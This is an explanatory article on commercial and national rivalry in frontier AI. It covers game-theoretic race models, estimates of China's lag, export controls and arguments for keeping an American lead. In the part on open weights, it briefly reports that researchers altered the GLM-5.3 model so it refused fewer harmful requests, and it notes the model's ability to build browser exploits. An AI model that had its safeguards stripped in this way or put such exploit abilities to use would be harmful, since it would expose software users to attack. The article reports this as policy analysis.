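# Commercial rivalry in frontier AI and the incentive for lesser or rogue actors to pursue dangerous capabilities

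## The contest at the AI frontier and the actors in it

Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems at a given time, whether or not their makers have released them. A few companies in the United States and a larger number in China compete to build them, and both governments treat the outcome as a matter of national power. The competition matters for safety because a system that writes good software can also write software for breaking into computers, and because several competitors argue that they cannot slow down while the others continue.

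### Who competes, and for what

The American field is small. OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and Elon Musk's xAI began as AI companies, while Google, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia started in other businesses. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as real contenders for first place. Scores from November 2026 support the inclusion of Anthropic and OpenAI. The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the index, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 169.

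China has dozens of model-makers. DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund, Z.ai (known in China as Zhipu AI) came out of Tsinghua University, and Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models. Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei each have their own model family. Even Meituan, a food-delivery company, released a model in June 2026, which according to Gul was trained only on Chinese chips. These companies compete with one another as hard as they compete with the Americans, so there is no single Chinese rival that an American company could negotiate restraint with.

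AI companies compete most immediately for revenue, and American companies earn most of it. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. But investors also bet on where a company will stand in some years' time. Z.ai took in $105 million in 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), put the company's market value at $65 billion in July 2026, roughly six hundred times that revenue and up from $7 billion when it listed its shares that January. Investors can also change their minds quickly about who is ahead. When DeepSeek released a model in January 2025 that seemed to match the best American ones, the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its value in a day.

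Much of the money goes on compute, the specialised chips that train and run the models. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, told TIME that compute is arguably the biggest single driver of AI progress. Since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. The gap between the leading companies is wider. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, cites an estimate that the top American developers can draw on about 16 times as much compute as the top Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) relays a Goldman Sachs projection that five big American companies will spend roughly $764 billion in 2026 and four Chinese companies $102 billion, though these figures cover more than frontier models.

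The US and Chinese governments also have stakes in the contest. In written testimony to the US House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, Chan described national programmes to bring AI into Chinese manufacturing, health care, research and public services, and added that China's military and security agencies have long wanted it for attack and defence. He said American export controls on advanced chips and a shortage of capital hold Chinese developers back. The White House called its AI plan "Winning the Race". Under that plan, CAISI tests Chinese frontier models and assesses the state of the international competition. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, describes the centre's work as helping to secure American leadership in AI. The US government therefore competes with China, restricts its supply of advanced chips and is one of the main judges of which country is ahead.

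### Leaders, trailing developers and outside actors

An actor's incentives depend on its position in the contest. A leader is a company or state at the frontier. A trailing developer builds its own general AI models but is months or more behind. By Gul's estimate, this group includes Meta and xAI as well as the Chinese companies. An outside actor is a state, criminal group or terrorist group that builds no frontier models but may obtain or use what others build.

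"Rogue" is a different sort of word. A rogue actor rejects or evades the rules that most others accept, and it may be of any size. A leading company that hid a dangerous system from its regulator would be rogue. A poor state that keeps its treaties is not, and neither is a company that merely happens to be behind, or Chinese. If the word meant "small" or "weak", the claim that weaker actors behave worse would be true by definition, and nobody could test it. (Writers on AI also speak of "rogue AI", a system that acts without permission, which is a separate subject.)

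These actors might seek, or accidentally release, dangerous capabilities, which are abilities of an AI system that could cause mass harm, chiefly in cyberattack, in biological or chemical weapons, or in improving AI without human control. In spring 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could by itself build sophisticated exploits (code that uses a flaw in a program to break into it) from start to finish. Anthropic at first gave the model only to trusted defenders of critical software. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that by September GLM-5.3, a model from Z.ai, had strong abilities of the same kind. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, so an outside check is useful. In a sealed test at Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions of the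 Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, but it failed against Chrome.

GLM-5.3 also has open weights. The weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines and alter it. Most Chinese developers release their best models this way, while the American leaders mostly sell access and keep the weights. A developer that sells access can monitor customers and cut them off, but it cannot take back weights it has released. Anyone with the weights can also tamper with the safeguards inside the model. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, describes how Anthropic's researchers altered GLM-5.3 so that it refused fewer harmful requests and still did most of its normal work. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that open weights also give defenders a strong free tool.

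Distillation is a way for a trailing developer to catch up. The developer sends a stronger model a great many questions, with or without its owner's consent, and trains its own model to produce similar answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused Chinese companies of covertly distilling Claude. ChinaTalk reports that Anthropic counted some 16 million exchanges, about 13 million of them by a company called MiniMax. Heffernan reports that when Moonshot faced similar accusations, China's embassy called them entirely unfounded.

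### The basic incentive

Most arguments about racing assume a speed-safety trade-off, in which time, staff and computing power devoted to safety slow a developer down. Suppose this holds, and two equally able developers, A and B, each choose once between a careful pace and a fast one. In this example, which uses invented numbers, finishing first is worth 10 and finishing second is worth 0. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of finishing first, so its expected payoff is 5. Each developer that goes fast also lowers both payoffs by 2, because it adds to the risk of a serious accident that would hurt them both.

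| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets −2, B gets 8 |
| **A is fast** | A gets 8, B gets −2 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

A does better by going fast whether B is careful (8 rather than 5) or also goes fast (1 rather than −2). The same is true for B, so both go fast and each gets 1, though each would have got 5 if both had been careful. This can happen even if neither is reckless or ill-informed. Game theorists call this structure a prisoner's dilemma. It becomes a race to the bottom when competitors keep lowering their precautions because the others do or might.

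The result depends on how bad it is to come second. Let *W* be the value of finishing first, *L* the value of finishing second and *d* the danger that each fast developer adds for both. Against a careful rival, A gets (*W* + *L*)/2 by being careful and *W* − *d* by going fast. Against a fast rival, A gets *L* − *d* by being careful and (*W* + *L*)/2 − 2*d* by going fast. In both cases, A does better by going fast exactly when (*W* − *L*)/2 is greater than *d*. If *W* is 10 and *d* is 2, the dilemma disappears once *L* is greater than 6. If *L* is 8, for example, a developer facing a careful rival gets 9 by being careful and 8 by going fast. The difference between *W* and *L* is known as enmity in formal race models.

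So the table holds only if being second is very damaging, and people with influence over the contest talk as if it were. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, has said of the American lead over China that "every month counts". That would be an odd thing to say about an ordinary market, where the second-largest firm often does well. It makes more sense if the leader gains a lasting military advantage, or if AI speeds up AI research so much that a small lead keeps growing.

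The trade-off is open to dispute. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the concrete safety measures campaigners ask for would set America back by perhaps 1 to 2 percent of the race. If that is right, a careful developer hardly falls behind, and the two rows of the table are nearly the same choice. Larger demands, such as a halt to frontier development, would slow a developer far more, which is why most people who want a halt want a mutual one under a treaty. A treaty that both sides could enforce would move them together to the top-left cell. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of frontier capabilities, whether one developer does it alone or several agree to it.

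### How far China trails

Unlike the developers in the table, real developers do not start level, and one with a long lead can give up some of it for safety and still finish first. But Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. Qian quotes him in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* and reports that nobody she asked in Washington could say how large a lead would be enough. The size of the current lead is easier to estimate.

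Epoch AI calculated from its index that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and that Chinese models have reached the same level seven months later on average, with a range of four to 14 months. For example, OpenAI's o3 came out on 16 April 2025 and scored 146.8. DeepSeek-V3.2 came out seven and a half months later, on 1 December, and scored slightly lower, at 144.6. The uncertainty ranges of those two scores overlap, however, and any single pair of models is weak evidence of the size of the gap.

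More recent estimates are similar. The latest general figure, published by 80,000 Hours in late 2026, puts the gap at six and a half months across dozens of tests. In spring 2026, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind, using nine benchmarks it chose itself, two of which had questions that developers could not have seen. Epoch AI, which compared open-weight models from any country with closed ones, found a smaller average lag of four months since January 2026. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could stretch the Chinese lag to as much as nine months.

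These figures are mostly based on release dates, which may understate the American lead. Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their strongest models in-house for months before releasing them, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk adds two months to account for this, raising Epoch's estimate from seven months to nine. The size of the adjustment is a personal estimate, since only the companies know what they have not yet released, but adjusting upward is plausible.

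Other measures make the two countries look almost level. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put the difference in performance at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. A small difference in performance can still mean a gap of many months. On Epoch's index, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored about 5 percent below the newest American model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was released ten days later and scored 152.0. DeepSeek-V3.2 also scored below what OpenAI had released in April. The choice of tests matters as well. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks when it released Kimi K3 in July 2026. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counted 30 on which Kimi beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 but only 12 on which it beat the stronger Claude Fable 5.

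The best current estimate is that China trails the United States by six to nine months in general AI ability. That lag is short enough for American leaders to feel pursued, but it still gives them some time for caution if they choose to use it. China keeps up partly by following American work, so if the Americans slowed down, each month of delay might shorten the lag by less than a month.

### Two questions and four positions

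Does the need to keep up make the leaders take risks they would otherwise avoid? Does it also push those behind or outside the contest, including trailing companies, weaker states, and criminal or terrorist groups, to develop dangerous capabilities?

People hold four main positions on this rivalry, and some hold more than one. The first is that competition makes the leading developers themselves take risks, as in the table. Defenders of the American lead respond that careful developers should stay in front, because whoever replaced them would be less careful. The third position is that whoever falls behind is the greater danger, since an actor that is already losing has less to lose by gambling. Sceptics think the race is overstated, either because coming second is less harmful than the competitors think or because the leaders have more room to slow down than they admit.

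## The case that competition makes leading developers take risks

Proponents of this position claim that even a conscientious developer in a close contest will take risks it dislikes, because caution would lose it ground and leave most of the danger in place. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) starts from the trade-off between speed and safety, and argues that a race also shortens the time left to learn how to control very capable AI and makes the United States and China less likely to do safety research together. On this account, officials unwilling to fall behind might come to accept a ten percent or greater chance of losing control of AI altogether.

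Rivalry has led careful people to accept more risk before. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, retells how Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, learned in 1942 that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the oceans. His first reaction was "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than run any chance of ending humanity. He later said he would stop if the chance was above about three in a million. The calculated chance was slightly lower, and the project continued. Polborn doubts that anyone could have known such a small probability so precisely, since the designers of an early hydrogen bomb got its yield wrong by a factor of two and a half. Nazi Germany was also less of a threat than Compton feared. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, recalled that a similar worry had helped discourage Hitler from building a bomb.

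The prisoner's dilemma explains why both sides in such a contest hurry, but not how much safety they give up or what would make them give up more.

### A race decided by capability minus safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple model of this competition that economists still use as a starting point. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At an enmity of 0 a team does not care who wins, and at 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

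Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing. If it chooses *s*, the trailing team can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just under *s* − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of about *s* − Δ. If the trailing team holds back, the leader succeeds with probability *s*, so the trailing team's expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). Holding back is at least as good as overtaking when *s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader therefore chooses a safety of Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ/*e* is greater than 1.

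With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. If enmity is only 0.5, safety rises to 0.4 and the chance of disaster falls to 60 percent. The trailing team never overtakes, because the leader gives up enough safety in advance to make overtaking not worthwhile.

The risk also depends on how many teams there are and what they know about one another. The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to teams with an enmity of 1 and random capabilities between 0 and 2.

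| What each team knows | Chance of disaster with two teams | Chance of disaster with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams raise the risk mainly because the best two are then likely to be closer in capability. Information raises it because a team that knows a rival is just behind also knows that caution could lose it the race, whereas a team that doesn't know where its rivals stand gains only a small chance of winning from each precaution it drops. However, adding teams makes the race safer if teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. Only weak teams drop precautions in that case, and the winner of a large field is seldom weak. In the model, the race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including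 its own. If that carries over to real developers, the public scores from Epoch AI and CAISI have a drawback, since they show each company how close its rivals are.

### Racing when the prize is not worth having

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, success is always worth something to the winner. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) drop that assumption in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a system that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people.) In their model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, they put a larger part of the total into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous. Above a critical number of firms, reaching AGI has a negative expected value, but the firms still race towards it.

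In an article by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where she teaches, Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part in the race, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

Suppose, for illustration, that AGI is worth 10 to the firm that builds it safely, that every firm loses 10 in a catastrophe, and that the chance of catastrophe is 60 percent. A firm with no rivals would expect 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10 = −2, so it would not build AGI. Now suppose three rivals are building it regardless. If the firm stays out, it expects −6, because it shares the danger with no chance of the prize. If it joins and has a one-in-four chance of winning, it expects 0.25 × 0.4 × 10 − 6 = −5, so joining is the smaller expected loss.

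This assumes that the fourth firm adds nothing to the danger. If its entry raised the chance of catastrophe from 60 percent to more than 68 percent, it would do better to stay out. The argument therefore applies better to a firm entering a crowded field than to the firm in front, which sets the pace for the others and could slow them by leaving. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that firms sometimes gain from a believable commitment to go slowly, because their rivals respond by slowing down too. In the model, a rule that binds everyone lets a firm be careful without losing its place, which is one reason some heads of AI companies might warn about the technology and ask for regulation while they keep investing.

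The finding about the number of developers is less secure than the finding about negative value, because Polborn reached the opposite result in his earlier paper. In that paper's model, each developer chooses how tightly to restrict its own technology, and the least restricted technology determines whether a catastrophe happens. When winning is worth little compared with the harm a catastrophe would do, a single developer is safest, two are the worst case, and competitors beyond the second reduce recklessness because a small gain in power is less likely to decide who wins in a large field. In both models, having a rival is more dangerous than having none. But they differ on whether a fourth or fifth developer makes things worse, so neither settles whether governments should encourage AI companies to merge.

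### Why a bigger catastrophe might not deter anyone

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even a very large shared danger would not frighten everybody into stopping, using a model first posted in December 2025. Two players are close to deploying AGI, and the first to deploy pays a cost *I*. With probability *p* the system is safe, and the first player gains its whole value *V*. Otherwise it ruins both players, and each loses *D*. Deploying first is then worth *pV* − (1 − *p*)*D* − *I*, and coming second is worth −(1 − *p*)*D*. The expected loss from ruin is the same in both cases, so it does not affect the choice. A player prefers to go first whenever *pV* is greater than *I*, however large *D* is.

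Suppose *p* is 0.8, *I* is 10, *V* is 40 and *D* is 200. The first player expects −18 and the second −40, so each tries to be first, although both would get 0 if neither deployed. Tan calls the range of *V* in which players deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region". With these numbers, it runs from 12.5 to 62.5. If the loss from ruin doubles to 400, the upper end rises to 112.5 and the lower end stays the same, so a worse catastrophe lowers the expected payoff from deployment without making deployment less likely.

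Tan's result depends on the assumption that if one player waits, the rival deploys at once, with the same chance of ruin. If waiting might lead the rival to wait as well, *D* no longer cancels, because restraint now has some chance of avoiding the catastrophe. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, treat the rival's pace as a choice. In their model, two rivals can maintain mutual restraint once the cost of misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan replies that their model describes the time before a race begins, while his describes a race already under way. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that racing makes an opponent more likely to race, so a country that hurries because its rival is hurrying may be partly responsible for the rival's haste. Tan's result is therefore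 strongest near the end of a race between players who have given up on influencing each other, and much weaker for developers who still have months or years to respond.

Good intentions can make matters worse in this model. Suppose a player believes that its own AGI has a 0.8 probability of being safe and its rival's only 0.7. To that player, going first seems to reduce the chance of catastrophe by ten percentage points. With a *D* of 200, that reduction is worth 20, twice the cost of deploying, so the player would go first even if the prize were worthless. Tan calls this incentive the saviour premium. It grows with the size of the catastrophe, so the developers most afraid of AI may hurry the most. If both players think their own AGI would be safer, both hurry. For the same reason, Tan doubts that a limited disaster would end the race, unless it led governments to change what the players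 stand to gain or lose.

Tan considers two such changes. One is a liability that falls only on the player who deploys, which breaks the symmetry between first and second. To stop every deployment that would do the two players together more expected harm than good, the liability must equal 2*D*, because each could lose *D*. Tan acknowledges that no company or state could put up twice the losses from a global catastrophe, and if nobody survived, nobody could collect the money. He therefore proposes that developers post money in advance and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate, even if no harm follows. A smaller sum would still raise the value at which deployment becomes worthwhile, and for disasters that people survive it could be large enough to matter.

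The other change is to share the prize. In the example with a *D* of 200, the second player would have to receive about 44 percent of the value before competition stopped causing premature deployment. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds profit-sharing to Armstrong and colleagues' model. Sharing should work there by reducing enmity, because a loser who receives a share loses less. But 44 percent is a lot to ask of a winner, especially a state that wants military superiority.

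### How much of the haste comes from the contest

Developers have other reasons to hurry besides rivals. They prefer to earn money sooner rather than later, and they do not bear all the harm they might cause. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate these reasons. His model covers the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three companies each divide their compute among serving customers, safety research and research on making models more capable. Safety research receives a fixed 5 percent.

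| | Share of compute for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They choose separately, but arriving early wins no prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule binds all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule in the last row is nearly a halt. If the companies could agree to at most one extra year, the period would last 30 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 47 percent.

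Gan then asks how much safer a month's delay must make the world before a company will accept it. He measures this in accumulated hazard, the sum of each month's risk, where 0.01 is roughly a one percent chance of catastrophe. Companies under a common rule accept another month if it lowers the total by 0.0025, which compensates them for being paid later. A racing company requires a reduction of about 0.083. Of this, 0.0025 is again for being paid later, 0.005 arises because each company counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, and 0.075, about nine-tenths of the whole, is for the better odds of winning the commercial prize that the company would give up by waiting.

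The nine-tenths figure is partly a result of how Gan set up his model. He assumed that racing companies would put half their compute into capability research, then set the strength of the contest to produce that split, rather than observing how strongly the prize rewards speed. The 75 percent is also an input, which he took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project.

Gan's account of the risk itself is more informative because he varies the assumptions. Moving from the race to the common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. If the contest is removed first, that step accounts for 63 of those points, or 91 percent. If each company must first take into account all the danger from its own research, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 33 percent, and removing the contest then accounts for only 39 percent of the total reduction. The average of the two shares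 is 65 percent. When Gan starts from a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, the two shares fall to 69 and 20 percent, and their average to 44 percent. Surveys of AI researchers that he cites give median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, though for AI in general and not for a period of all-out racing. Below about 12 percent, no strength of contest in his model produces the racing he assumed. Competition is a substantial cause of haste in the cases his model can fit, but whether it is the main cause depends on how dangerous one thinks AI is.

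Gan's companies also respond to one another's precautions. If one of them alone adopts the slow pace of the common rule, the other two cut their research share only from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. If all three must raise safety research from 5 to 25 percent of their compute, they race harder, and the chance falls to about 54 percent. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, calls for internal controls and outside audits but sets no limit on speed. Gan concludes that the accord could reduce risk somewhat but would not change the reward for hurrying.

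### When competition makes firms wait

Competition can also make firms delay a release. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can each release an AI product now or later. A release reveals whether the product is safe. A firm that waits can test its product privately, but such tests may miss a fault. Because the firms build their products in similar ways, one firm's release also gives the other information about its own product. Each therefore has a reason to let its rival go first.

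In this example, the numbers are invented but the payoffs follow the model. Two firms' products are either both safe or both unsafe, with a 20 percent chance that they are unsafe. A firm with the whole market earns 1 in each of two periods if its product is safe, and loses 5 before withdrawing it if it is unsafe. If both firms release at once, they split the market and these gains or losses, so each expects 0.3. If one firm waits, sees that its rival's product is safe and then takes 40 percent of the market in the second period, it expects 0.32, so waiting is better. If the early firm keeps so many customers that the late one gets only 30 percent, waiting yields only 0.24, so both firms release immediately.

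Whether competition speeds firms up or slows them down thus depends on the advantage of being first and on how likely the product is to be unsafe. Choi and colleagues find that as this likelihood rises, firms first race to the bottom, then fewer release early than would be best for their joint profits, and finally none release early. Sometimes a race occurs only because each firm expects the other to rush. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, also find that two evenly matched firms may both pause, provided their systems are not far beyond what is safe.

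This is a good objection to the claim that competition always produces haste, but it applies best to ordinary product failures. Choi and colleagues assume that a firm can end the harm from an unsafe product by withdrawing it. That is true of a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but not of open weights that thousands of people have downloaded or a system that has escaped the firm's control. A firm also gains nothing from watching a rival's experiment if the experiment might destroy them both.

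### What the models take for granted

All of these models include a trade-off between safety and speed or power, and the size of that trade-off can matter more than anything else in them. In the race that Armstrong and colleagues describe, two teams with capabilities between 0 and 2 and full knowledge of each other face a 42 percent chance of disaster. If capabilities range from 0 to 50 instead, complete safety sets a team back by only a fiftieth of the distance between the weakest and the strongest, and the chance of disaster falls to about 2 percent. Astral Codex Ten's low estimate of the cost of safety measures is closer to the second case, in which a leader can choose complete safety and stay ahead unless a rival is very near. But Anthropic's nearest rival is OpenAI, not a company in China, so a long national lead does not guarantee that a company is far ahead of its nearest rival.

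The models also simplify the competitors by giving each developer a single aim and a known chance of catastrophe. The people who run AI companies disagree widely about the danger, and that disagreement could make a race worse. In Polborn's model, every player ends up with the same weak restrictions, and only the most reckless player's preferences determine how weak they can be. A developer that wrongly thinks AI is safe would have much the same effect on its rivals as one that does not care. The models also leave out pressures toward caution, such as customers who avoid unreliable products and employees who might resign.

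None of these economists estimated a model from the decisions of real AI companies either. Tan offers some evidence of how companies behave, including OpenAI's closure in 2024 of its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling very capable AI. But even a company without rivals might close a safety team because of an internal quarrel, a shortage of money or a belief that the work was failing. To show that competition was the cause, we would need to know how the company would have behaved without it. The formula for the leader's safety provides the nearest available test. If rivalry is the cause, a leader's precautions should weaken when a competitor closes in and recover when the lead grows.

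## The case for staying ahead of less careful rivals

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a developer with a larger lead can take more safety precautions. Defenders of the American lead similarly accept that a close race is dangerous, and conclude that careful developers should try to get further ahead, because stopping would let someone worse take the lead.

The argument has a company version and a national version. Anthropic uses the first to explain why it builds frontier models even though it fears AI. American officials use the second to explain why the United States must not let China catch up. Both depend on four premises: somebody will build very capable AI, it matters who builds it first, a lead provides time for safety work, and only those at the frontier have much influence over how others behave.

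### The four premises

kouteiheika, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, quotes a passage in which Anthropic describes its work as a "calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming regardless, Anthropic reasons, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. A company that quits removes its own contribution and leaves its rivals' work in place. This is plausible for any single company in a field with several strong competitors. It is less plausible for the United States as a whole, since Chinese developers keep up partly by following American work. If all the American companies stopped, the same capabilities would probably still arrive, but later.

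The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known case for the second premise in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. His example is the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition fought Iraq, which had the world's fourth-largest army but technology 20 to 30 years behind the coalition's. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost all mental work, to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He thinks a lead of one to three years could then be as decisive as the coalition's was. This could hold even against a nuclear power, because the leader might be able to find and disable its rival's submarines and missile launchers.

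Anthropic puts more weight on repression. Its *2028* (2026) argues that dictators have always needed many people to watch and punish everyone else, and that AI could remove this limit on their power. It also points out that if a Chinese company had built a model like Claude Mythos Preview first, the Chinese government would have had first use of its hacking abilities. This example is better evidence than the Gulf War because the model exists, but it supports a smaller claim. GLM-5.3 followed by September, so being first with Mythos gave a lead of only months.

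The third premise, that a leader can use part of its lead to work on safety, makes this an argument about safety. Aschenbrenner says a leader could "cash in" part of its lead by pausing for six months during an intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly improves AI, or by moving much of its compute to research on keeping its systems under control. A leader two years ahead would still be 18 months ahead after such a pause, but one two months ahead could not pause at all. Anthropic thinks the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if it enforced its chip controls better and stopped distillation. The present lead is six to nine months, so a six-month pause would use up at least two-thirds of it.

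The fourth premise is partly about research. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says that some dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability, and that some safety methods work only on large models. Researchers limited to much weaker models might therefore miss the most serious problems. Anthropic admits that the trade-off is difficult, because safety research at the frontier could itself speed up the arrival of dangerous technology. The need for strong models is real, but it does not show that every safety-minded group must train its own, since outside researchers could do some of this work if developers gave them enough access.

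Staying ahead could also give the leader influence over rivals. Anthropic expects talks with China on AI safety to go best when the United States is far ahead. Aschenbrenner would wait until the United States was clearly going to win, then offer China non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for rules on safety and the spread of weapons.

Aschenbrenner doubts that a treaty could work before one side has won the race. The arms control agreements of the 1980s left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of warheads each, so a side that secretly built more would have gained little. If a few months' lead in AI could be decisive, a country that broke a treaty could gain a decisive advantage. But a rival that expected to lose everything might attack before the winner offered terms, a risk that also worries Aschenbrenner.

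### How the argument shapes American policy

David Sacks was arguing against regulation when he said that "every month counts". Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* reports that he said it in June 2026 while opposing an "FDA for AI", an agency that would approve AI systems as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. He put the American lead at six to nine months. A year earlier, Alper's *China is only 3-6 months behind US in AI, Trump official says* (2025) reported that he put the lead at three to six months and also warned against too much regulation. On the third premise, a longer lead should leave more room for precautions, but Sacks's advice did not change when his estimate rose by three months.

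The White House's *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* (2025) is the official statement of the national version. In it, Sacks, Marco Rubio and the science adviser Michael Kratsios write that the United States is in a race for "global dominance", which they compare to the space race. They expect the country with the largest AI ecosystem to set the world's standards, which is a version of the fourth premise.

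To win the AI race, America's AI Action Plan calls for fewer regulations, faster building permits for data centres, more exports of American AI to allies and stricter enforcement of chip controls. It also calls for investment in safety research, including work on understanding what happens inside models and keeping them under control. But it calls for American companies to be "unencumbered by bureaucratic red tape", so it treats rules on developers mainly as an obstacle. It also encourages American companies to release open weights, which could spread American standards abroad but would let Chinese developers download the same models.

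In September 2026, President Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News.

The government tries to preserve the lead mainly through export controls. Successive administrations have restricted sales to China of the best AI chips and the machines that make them, but until November 2026 a Chinese company could legally rent the same chips in another country. 80,000 Hours describes four Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia in 2025 with suitcases that each held 15 hard drives of training data. They planned to train a model on about 300 rented servers and fly home with it.

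In November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security tried to close this route with a rule meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the existing restrictions (BIS, 2026). Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that provides a large amount of compute to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold equals the computing power of about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

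The rule can also apply to chips already in place, because a foreign data centre needs permission if it later starts renting them to Chinese companies above the threshold (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). Most shipments of advanced chips to five countries (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand) now need a licence because of the risk that the chips will end up in China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

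The government has not always acted as if every month counted. In January 2026 it approved sales to China of the H200, one of Nvidia's top chips, although Beijing told Chinese companies to hold off buying it. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had argued for more sales, saying they would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Sacks also pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's sales abroad while he worked at the White House. 80,000 Hours points out that Nvidia stood to profit and that Sacks held stakes in hundreds of AI-related companies.

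The November rule also removed a Biden-era restriction on exporting the weights of advanced models, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The restriction was part of a set of regulations that the Trump administration had already said it would not enforce. American policy is therefore a compromise between the argument for staying ahead and the interests of companies that want to sell abroad.

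### Who decides how a leader's technology is used

In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to give up two restrictions, one on mass surveillance of Americans and the other on fully autonomous weapons. In late February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic challenged the label in court. Within hours of Trump's order, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified systems, and said the agreement contained protections on the same two subjects.

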